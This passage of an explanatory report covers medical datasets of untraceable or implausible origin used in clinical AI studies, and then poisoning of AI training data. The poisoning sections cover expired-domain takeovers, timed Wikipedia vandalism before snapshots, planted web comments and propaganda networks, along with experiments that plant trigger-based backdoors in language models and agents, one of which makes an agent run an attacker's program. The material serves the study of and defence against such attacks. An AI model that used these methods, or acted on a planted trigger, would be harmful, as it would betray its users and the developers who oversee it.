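Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that some of those studies named their own sources for the stroke data: two cited clinics in Bangladesh, another cited clinical volunteers, and another cited health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, a statistician on Gibson's team, said most of these authors were "clearly lying", since they gave different sources for the same table. However, an author could have copied a false source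 from an earlier paper in good faith. The description of *Stroke Prediction Dataset*, a table of the same name on another repository, gives only a "Confidential Source" and restricts the data to educational use.

### What the odd patterns prove

According to Retraction Watch, the two Kaggle tables contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values. Gibson said anyone who ran basic checks would have seen at once that the tables did not look like real data.

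Real medical records have gaps because staff skip tests, patients miss appointments and clinics record different things. If a table has ten measurements, each missing independently for 5% of patients, about 60% of its rows (0.95¹⁰) will be complete. A table with hardly any gaps is therefore suspicious, though the uploader may have deleted the incomplete rows.

How suspicious duplicates are depends on the size of the table and the precision of its measurements. A table that gives age in years, BMI to one decimal place and glucose in whole units, with 80, 200 and 100 possible values respectively, allows 1.6 million combinations. Five thousand patients form about 12.5 million pairs, so if every combination were equally likely, about eight pairs would match by chance. With 100,000 patients there are about five billion pairs, and roughly 3,100 would match. Real measurements cluster around common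 values, which increases the number of matches, while extra columns reduce it. Thousands of duplicates would therefore be highly suspicious in a small table with precise measurements but could arise by chance in a very large, coarse one. Some developers also deliberately copy the rows of patients with a rare disease to balance the data.

These patterns make the tables implausible as raw hospital records, but they do not prove that anyone invented the patients. Gibson and colleagues seem to have become more cautious. The abstract of their February preprint, quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Friday Roundup* (2026), described both tables as "likely to be simulated or fabricated". The abstract published in June says only that their authenticity could not be verified. The newsletter writer manlius, in *When data and methods cannot be traced, science stops being falsifiable*, also argues that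 unusually clean data does not demonstrate fabrication, though it prevents independent verification. Even without proof of fabrication, doctors have no reason to trust a prediction based on patients nobody can trace.

High accuracy does not make the data more credible. If a program generated the rows by giving older people with high glucose a greater chance of stroke, a model could learn that rule from most of the table and predict the remaining rows well. Its score would measure how closely it had learned the program's rule, which may have little relation to stroke risk in real patients.

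Invented data is harmless when it is honestly labelled and people use it for practice. Uddin's (2025) *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset* contains 50,000 records that GPT-4o generated to imitate the Kaggle stroke table. Uddin deliberately left some values missing so that users could practise dealing with them. A forger could do the same, so a table with a normal number of missing values may still be fake.

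The evidence of invention is stronger in a case that became public in November 2026. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes more than a dozen papers that reported making such predictions with high accuracy. Their fingerprints came from several Kaggle datasets, but all the images appear to originate in a single older collection that contains no blood types. The fingerprints may be genuine, but somebody must have added the blood-type labels later, with no obvious way of knowing them. If the labels were random, no model could predict them for people outside its training data, so the high accuracy would need another explanation, such as prints of the same finger in both the training set and the test set.

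### From a table to a clinic

The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles went beyond comparing algorithms and made practical recommendations. Developers had built 11 of the models into tools for computers or phones, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when the study came out in June 2026.

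Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three further models had been used in clinical practice, but it seems to consist of the developers' own statements. According to Retraction Watch, one article said that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third that its authors were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. An intention to use a model is weaker evidence than a record of its use, and some of these authors may have exaggerated to make their work look important.

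Nobody appears to have identified a patient whom one of these models harmed. A patient with a falsely low score might go without treatment, and one with a falsely high score might receive treatment they did not need. To show that this had happened, someone would have to find a medical decision that the model's output changed and show that the patient did worse as a result. That would be hard, because a doctor who consults an online calculator may not record which one.

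Caltech and the University of Southern California hold a medical device patent that cites one of the models, though the citation does not show that the device contains it. No policy document cited any of the 125 studies, but 86 review articles did. Barnett described "a kind of laundering effect", in which few readers of a review check the original data. Stroke research relies heavily on Kaggle. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, covered ten papers that used data from Kaggle and only three that used electronic health records. Readers may assume that ten papers in agreement studied ten different groups of patients, when several may have used the same dataset.

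### Photographs of drooping faces

Drooping on one side of the face can be a sign of a stroke, but it is also the main sign of Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial nerve that usually clears up by itself. A useful stroke detector has to tell the two apart. The Kaggle dataset "Facial droop and facial paralysis image" made this impossible because many of the people in its supposed stroke pictures had Bell's palsy.

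The uploader described the dataset as 1,024 images of "different patients". Barnett and Gibson traced the pictures with a reverse image search and found duplicates, infants and celebrities, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. The pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde, in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, adds that there were drawings and before-and-after pictures from a plastic surgeon's website. Smut Clyde is openly hostile to the researchers who used the images, but quotes the uploader's explanation that the pictures were "collected from google images" for an experiment in generating images. That explanation should have been enough to keep the pictures out of medical research.

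In December 2025 *Scientific Reports* published a paper that used this dataset and another to train a system for detecting strokes in real time. The journal retracted it on 29 June 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, the journal said in its retraction notice that identifiable faces appeared without any information about ethical oversight or whether anyone had confirmed the diagnoses. The journal also removed the paper's text to protect the people in the pictures.

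Barnett had asked Kaggle to take the dataset down because it was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle did not. He then matched four of the photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. Several seemed to show a girl photographed for that paper, and the journal required written permission to reuse its images. Barnett alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle, and by July 2026 Kaggle had removed the dataset. The copyright claim probably succeeded because it was easier to judge. A publisher can point to the original picture, while checking a diagnosis would require the patient's medical records.

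The dataset's page now shows an error message with no explanation. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it notifies the uploader when it removes a dataset, but did not answer a question about how it informs users. Someone who downloaded the pictures earlier may therefore never learn that anything was wrong with them.

Kaggle says the stroke and diabetes tables break none of its rules. A spokesperson said that the site relies on its community to report where data comes from, that synthetic data is "entirely legitimate", and that the datasets are for developing and comparing models and should not be the main evidence in medical studies. A representative also told Gibson that the company was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data. The distinction between practice material and medical evidence is sensible, and a site with more than 550,000 datasets cannot control how people use each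 one. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician who helped develop the reporting guidelines, made a similar point, but he thought repositories should improve their documentation. The distinction only helps if users can tell which datasets are for practice, and neither table's description gave them enough information to do so.

### Photographs of children

The origin of a dataset used in autism research is better known. According to Smut Clyde, in 2019 a retired engineer collected 2,940 photographs of children from the internet, labelled half of them autistic and put them on Kaggle. Dominy (2026) reports in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* that the pictures came from autism-related websites and that nobody had verified them. The engineer wanted to train a model to detect autism from a child's face.

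A photograph on an autism website may show an autistic child, a brother, a friend or a child from a stock photograph. Doctors diagnose autism from behaviour and development, so nobody can confirm from a picture alone that a child is autistic. If the two halves of the dataset came from different kinds of website, a model could also have told them apart by lighting or picture quality. There is also no sign that the children or their families agreed to this use of the pictures.

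Dominy cites an estimate from an investigation by the science magazine *The Transmitter* that more than 90 published papers had used the data by December 2025. Smut Clyde cites the same investigation but says the figure includes preprints. A reviewer discovered the problem in a paper awaiting publication. By December 2025, the publisher Springer Nature had retracted or removed nearly 40 publications. *PLOS One* retracted two papers that month. In April 2026, the journal *Heliyon* attached an expression of concern to another paper, whose authors said they had not known about the problem.

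The dataset remained available after Kaggle took the original down. Its creator put it on Google Drive, and other people uploaded copies to Kaggle and to another repository, Mendeley. One copy had grown to 3,374 images, so a journal that searched only for the original name or file would have missed some of the papers that used the dataset. *Copycats*, discussed earlier, found the same kind of copying with skin photographs.

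### Covid datasets made from other datasets

Researchers had already produced poor medical models during the pandemic by building them quickly from whatever data was online. In a 2021 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Michael Roberts, Derek Driggs and colleagues assessed models for diagnosing Covid-19 from chest images. Of the 415 papers they examined, only 62 passed two standard checklists for quality and reproducibility, according to IEEE Spectrum. None of the models in those 62 papers was fit for clinical use, although clinics were already using two of them.

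The review gave the name "Frankenstein datasets" to collections assembled from other collections and released under a new name. A developer who combines one of these with one of its sources, without knowing they are related, gets many images twice. Suppose two collections of 1,000 X-rays have 600 in common, and the developer merges them and sets aside a random fifth for testing. Of the 2,000 files, 1,200 have a duplicate, and for each of these in the test set, there is about an 80% chance that its duplicate is in the training set. About 48% of the test images are therefore copies of training images. A model that classifies 70% of new X-rays correctly and has memorised all the copies would score about 84% (0.48 × 100% + 0.52 × 70%).

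In 16 of the 62 studies, the healthy lungs all belonged to children, while the Covid patients were adults. The papers did not mention this in their methods. A model could therefore do well by telling adults from children.

Another review reached a similar conclusion about Covid models in general. Wynants and colleagues examined 232 algorithms for diagnosing patients or predicting how ill they would become, and found none fit for clinical use and only two promising enough for further testing (MIT Technology Review, 2021). Van Calster, who has also studied Covid models, told Retraction Watch that image-based models had the worst data quality problems.

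### Papers that followed the warnings

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the stroke or diabetes table, fewer than 6% of the 125. In May, Retraction Watch counted 11 of the papers in Springer Nature journals, 11 in MDPI journals and nine in Elsevier journals. All three publishers said they were investigating or would investigate. Publishers have to give authors time to respond, so more retractions may follow. The stroke table is still available, and researchers have continued to use it. At least two papers published in 2026 used the facial droop pictures.

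Some authors defended the stroke table by pointing to its popularity. When Gibson and Barnett questioned one paper on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research, its corresponding author listed 25 other articles that had used the same data. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April because its authors could not show where the data came from or that it was accurate. In July, a new preprint justified using the table because it was "widely adopted", and said that more than 100 articles had used it. That figure came from Barnett and his colleagues, who had counted the articles to show how far the problem had spread.

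In *Unlocking stroke prediction*, Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues use the same reasoning in place of ethical review. They describe the stroke table as "a well-known secondary dataset" and conclude that they needed no ethical approval. Their data availability statement links to the table but calls it the Pima Indians diabetes dataset, which is a different collection.

Other researchers know about the problem and use the data anyway. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Regression and Classification Models* describes the few public stroke datasets as coming from unknown and unverified sources, and attributes this to hospitals' reluctance to share patient data. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* discloses more than most papers. It says the researchers could not confirm whether their 1,000 records came from real patients, and it uses the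 data only to compare methods. That use is defensible as long as nobody later uses the model in a clinic. But a disclaimer in the methods section is easy to overlook, and one of the stroke papers made clinical recommendations even though it acknowledged that its data had no known origin.

Nobody knows how common such datasets are. Gibson and Barnett suspect that thousands of papers may be affected across several repositories. However, they chose the stroke and diabetes tables because these were widely used and had no clear origin, so the two cannot be treated as typical. They plan to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether this is, in Barnett's words, "an enormous problem" or they were "just unlucky". If they choose the datasets at random and find that 30 are unsuitable for medical research, their estimate of 30% will have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. No results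 appear to be public yet.

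## How false records get into open data

Anyone with a Kaggle account can upload a table of patient records. The makers of the much larger collections behind image generators and chatbots decide what to copy, but they cannot check most of it. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of an American intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public data fully. An outsider therefore only has to put a false record where somebody will copy it and make it good enough to pass the automatic filters.

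### Buying an expired web address

LAION-400M, like LAION-5B, is a list of image links with captions, about 408 million of them. The list never changes, but whoever controls a website can change the pictures on it. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put a different picture at the old address. The new owner cannot alter the caption, so a model trained on data downloaded after that learns to connect it with the new picture.

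In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of ten web-scale datasets, and later three more, an attacker could take over by buying expired domains. They looked up every domain in the datasets from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. If all four lookups failed, they counted the domain as expired and checked whether it was for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images.

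| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Older lists generally contain more expired domains, but new lists are not safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release someone could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

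An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of the original ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset. By this strict standard, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. CC-3M, a dataset from 2018, still had at least 29 downloads a month.

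Very few images may be enough to corrupt a model. The team replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the altered copy. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

The researchers also checked whether anyone had already done this by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC-3M they found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with at least one altered image, so they could have missed a small attack.

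Six of the datasets now include checksums (hashes) that a download program can use to verify the images. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include them.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Developers copy Wikipedia from snapshots because it does not allow crawlers to copy the live site. It takes a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do so preserves it permanently.

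An attacker therefore has to know when the copying program will reach a particular article. The program works through the articles in numerical order at a steady speed and takes nearly a day, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate the time from the previous snapshot:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, tᵢ is the moment the program reaches article i, and a prime marks the same times in the previous snapshot. If the program reached an article five hours and ten minutes into the previous snapshot, it should reach that article at about 5:10 a.m. in a snapshot that starts at midnight. Wikipedia does not publish tᵢ′, but the article's edit history narrows it down, because the snapshot contains the last edit before the copy and lacks the next one. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow it further. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour.

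The attacker must edit a page before the program copies it, but late enough that nobody removes the edit first. Volunteers took more than an hour to revert about 32% of the edits they reverted. Allowing for errors in timing, Carlini and colleagues calculated that at least 6.5% of edits timed this way would reach the English snapshot. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions were often easier targets because the program copies them faster and its timing varies less.

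The researchers based these estimates on 18 months of past edits because they thought it would be wrong to vandalise Wikipedia. The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit gets through than as the share of the encyclopedia one person could falsify, since Wikipedia would block an account that tried to falsify that much. An attacker who cared about one article could still try several times. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, and Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order.

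Wikipedia's share of training data has shrunk. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, Google's 2018 language model, but accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection. Nearly all the rest of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, so an attacker targeting newer models has more to gain from tampering with ordinary websites than with Wikipedia.

### Comments under other people's articles

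Many websites let visitors add text of their own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under an article would end up in a training set. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of getting through each stage:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

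They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comment systems on 3.4%. On archived pages that had comments, they replaced the real ones with invented questions and answers, about 38 words long on average. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the invented comments. They then applied Dolma 3's published filters. Rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a filter for English let through 40.4% of those, and a program that grades quality let through 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three.

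The chance of success on a randomly chosen page is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents, which has been enough to create a backdoor.

Most of the 190,000 pages have nowhere to comment. An attacker who skipped those would have to post only about 6,300 comments, and fewer if they chose pages in English. Graf and colleagues automatically posted comments on copies of WordPress, the most common comment system, running on their own computers.

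On real websites, though, many comments would never appear. Only about 23% of the pages with comment systems accept comments from people without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to check about 820,000 random pages instead of 190,000. Spam filters and moderators would remove some comments, and the crawler would have to return to the page while the rest were still there. The simulation left out these obstacles because it replaced comments that had already passed moderation and been crawled with the false text. The 0.13% is therefore probably too high for comments posted at random, though choosing pages carefully could make up for part of the difference.

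Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. The 0.13% is how much of the data is exposed, not how much one attacker could corrupt. Corrupting all of it would mean commenting on about 70 million pages in a crawl of 2.1 billion.

A comment's wording had little effect on whether it passed the filters. The researchers had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite comments based on earlier results, but the rewritten ones passed no more often. This is probably because the filters grade whole pages, so a short comment is kept or discarded along with the article above it.

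Wording matters more when developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training, as some now do. Rephrasing removes gibberish but preserves most of the false statements that a reader would understand. When Graf and colleagues tried it, 65.3% of the comments claiming that one company was better than another kept that claim, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents.

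Advertisements turned out to be useless to an attacker. They appear on many more pages than comments do, and anyone can buy one, but 92.9% of the roughly one million advertising slots in the Common Crawl sample were empty. Browsers fill these slots by running code when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl's program doesn't run that code. Graf and colleagues visited 10,000 pages with a program that does. Most of the advertisements loaded in separate frames whose contents didn't become part of the page's text, and none of the text that did appear came from an advertiser.

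### What the comments did to small models

Graf and colleagues also trained language models on data containing such comments. The false texts favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers wrote 60 texts for each pair, used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test. In the test, they measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a text favouring the chosen company than to the same text with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data did so between 51% and 57% of the time.

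After this first round of training, developers normally do instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers to requests. The researchers did this with clean data and repeated the test. The table shows the rise, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size for two shares of false text.

| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% false | Before tuning, 0.1% false | After tuning, 0.001% false | After tuning, 0.1% false |
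|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the larger models were at least as easy to influence as the smaller ones. Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. With 0.1% false text, the smallest model kept about 40% of its bias and the largest about 14%. The remaining differences of two or three points may be chance, since each score is based on only 20 test texts for each pair of companies. Comments without marks separating question from answer, which would be the hardest to notice, had no measurable effect on the largest model after tuning.

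Changing a model's preference also seems to take far more text than creating a backdoor. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, placing that many comments would take nearly eight million attempts. The experiment is weak evidence that comments could change a commercial model's preferences, because commercial models are much larger than those tested and get more elaborate tuning.

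### Propaganda sites and traps for crawlers

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a group of websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network's roughly 150 sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, copied from Russian state media, officials and influencers. If a crawl of 2.1 billion pages captured all these articles, they would make up about 0.17% of it.

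Few people seem to read these articles. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Some researchers conclude that the network writes for large language models (LLMs), a tactic they call "LLM grooming". But low readership does not prove that aim, since propagandists also have to justify their budgets and may do so by the number of articles they publish.

The material could also reach training data through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing the network's sites, along with other sources under European Union sanctions, from the training data of a model for 34 European languages. It gives no count of the pages removed and reports no test of whether removing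 them made the model repeat Russian propaganda less.

One campaign by opponents of AI companies, Poison Fountain, asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages, where crawlers will find them but human visitors won't, according to Futurism. A volunteer has written *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for a popular forum program that serves this data automatically. By default, it also lists the pages in robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should avoid, so a crawler that obeys the file should never collect them. Nobody appears to have measured how much of this data gets into training sets.

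Members of a Reddit group have had more visible success. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that the group has 46,000 followers and that its false stories are written as personal accounts, which AI systems favour. One of the group's running jokes was that Vice President J.D. Vance had died of rabies. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-written answer stating that Vance had died and had infected Donald Trump, who had also died. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) blames both the group and the software, which combined several sources and generated false connections between them.

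### Training, live search or a lack of other sources

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so an answer like DuckDuckGo's does not require poisoned training data. A false page found in the search affects the answer at once, without changing the model. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Although the article's title refers to training data, that is much too fast for training, so the chatbots must have found the page in a search.

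Discussions of the Pravda network often blur this difference. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. The test did not examine training data, and heise online's *Poisoning training data* notes that the network was also thought to be targeting live searches. The Alliance for Securing Democracy nevertheless took the result to mean that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data.

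Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because they found few other sources. A "data void" is a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times in each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all of these citations were in answers to questions about obscure details. The researchers argued that successful grooming should have affected answers on well-known topics too.

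They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for wording some to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. But their own evidence is limited, because the 416 answers come from just 13 questions. Counting citations also reveals little about what a model learned in training, since a citation shows that the chatbot found the page in a search.

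A data void does not rule out manipulation either. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which monitors disinformation online, gives the example of a Russian claim in July 2026 to have captured a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. GDI says this never happened, so mainstream media did not cover it. Inventing an event therefore creates both a false story and a data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could exploit voids but doubt that the Pravda network does so deliberately, because it translates pro-Russian material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

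GDI asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, about claims of this kind. Both repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers, often with a warning. Mistral presented it as true in about 34% of all its answers and Claude in about 20%. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, some answers presented the capture as fact and others stated that there was no evidence for it. The claim was almost certainly too recent to be in either model's training data.

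According to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), the British think tank Demos studied claims by a Russian organisation under European Union sanctions. Demos warned that propagandists place false material on sites that look trustworthy so that chatbots will find it through live search and treat it as reliable.

The largest test so far is more reassuring. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that wrote 6,000 questions based on Russian propaganda and on news reports about Ukraine, then put them to five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about propaganda themes agreed with the propaganda, and the share was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often.

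| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers | Share supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | from 10 chatbots | about 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, mostly on obscure claims | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | claims by one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | 20% and 34% |
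| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | propaganda themes and Ukraine news | nearly 90,000 | under 10% |

Much of the variation probably comes from which questions were asked, although the models and the ways of counting also differ. GDI looked for topics on which the models were likely to fail, while Greene and Shapiro covered a much wider range of topics. How often an ordinary user gets a false answer depends on how often people ask about obscure claims, and the companies that run the chatbots have not published that figure.

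Live search explains the clearest cases, and it does the most harm where reliable coverage is missing. Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much. When GDI kept 191 such sites out of Claude's search results, they almost disappeared from its sources, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed. The sample was only 34 pairs of answers, but the result is plausible because other websites may well have carried the same claims.

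The network's pages may still influence models through training, and the percentages in the table can neither confirm this nor rule it out. To detect such an influence, researchers could switch off a model's web search and ask it about false claims that circulated before its developers collected the training data. A better test would compare two models whose training data differed only in whether it included the network's pages.

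## Training experiments with deliberately planted records

Outsiders can train smaller models of their own, with and without planted records, and compare the results, since they cannot retrain a commercial chatbot with a propaganda network's pages removed.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of a language model's training data or only a certain number of documents. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that the attacker needs a share, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if that were true.

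The team trained models of four sizes from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the training text. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A poisoned model should write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

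The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents had no such effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which make up a smaller share of the training text as it grows.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents |
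|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the share had mattered, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. All four shares are far below Kearns and Li's limit for errors on ordinary inputs.

Clean text probably doesn't dilute the backdoor because it never contains the trigger, so training on more of it doesn't teach the model to stop responding to the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution that does occur.

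An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general faces a different calculation. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures that damage on clean text as

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

where ε is the poisoned share of the training text and P is the model's perplexity. Δ follows an approximate power law, which means that multiplying the share by a given factor multiplies the damage by a constant factor. The exact relationship depends on the model's size and on how far its training has progressed. For this purpose the share does matter, and 250 documents in 260 billion tokens would achieve almost nothing.

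In two other experiments, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. In one, they resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of planted ones needed, and the chatbot still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

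These results don't show that 250 web pages could put a dangerous backdoor in a commercial chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the team did not put its poisoned models through the safety training that commercial models receive. Commercial models also train on far more text. JoyAI-LLM Flash trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, about 80 times the largest amount in the experiment, and nobody has tested whether the same number of planted documents would still work at that scale.

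### Making an agent run a command

A harder target is an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as running commands on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text containing planted documents. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent in three stages: examples of good answers and commands, training in safe behaviour, and practice on tasks that a program could mark.

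The team tested two triggers. One was a string of rare symbols, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which might appear in the victim's own request. The agent attempted each test request 32 times, and the attack counted as successful if at least one attempt contained the malicious command. The results below are from the end of the clean training.

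| Planted documents | Model size | Trigger | Share of training text | Successful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 billion | file path | 0.00005% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | rare symbols | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | rare symbols | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | rare symbols | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | rare symbols | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | 4 billion | rare symbols | 0.1% | 10.5% |
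| about 500,000 | 4 billion | file path | 0.1% | 92.7% |

The 250-document result does not hold for this behaviour. Planting 250 documents had no effect at any model size, and planting 2,500 had almost none. The three results for 50,000 documents are hard to interpret because each comes from a single training run and the models had different amounts of clean text. It therefore remains unclear whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training data matters here. Even repeated runs differed widely, with success ranging from 24% to 84% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the path trigger and a 0.1% share.

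Counting 32 attempts as one also makes the attack look more reliable than it is. About 51% of single attempts contained the command in the most successful case, and 1.8% did for the rare symbols. If that 1.8% chance were the same for every request, 32 attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. The observed rate was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of requests.

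The clean training did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the path trigger worked on 92.0% of requests after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor either, since the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks and almost never produced the command without the trigger. Documents that stated the planted rule as a fact worked much better than imitations of a conversation, so filtering out text that looks like a chat transcript would miss the more effective documents.

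Larger models kept more of this backdoor, whereas the larger models in Graf and colleagues' experiment lost more of their planted preference for a company. This may be because later training reshapes the ordinary answers that a preference affects, but leaves a backdoor alone if its trigger never appears in that training. Both experiments used small models, so neither trend is certain to continue at larger sizes.

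Planting half a million documents would also take nearly 400 million attempts, at the odds estimated earlier for comments on web pages. Hu and colleagues counted commands that the agent wrote, and a system that asks the user before running a downloaded program could still stop those commands from running.

### False medical articles

False statements can do harm without a trigger if people ask about their subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical articles in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. GPT-3.5 wrote the articles, at less than $100 for 50,000. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team produced 150,000 within 24 hours.

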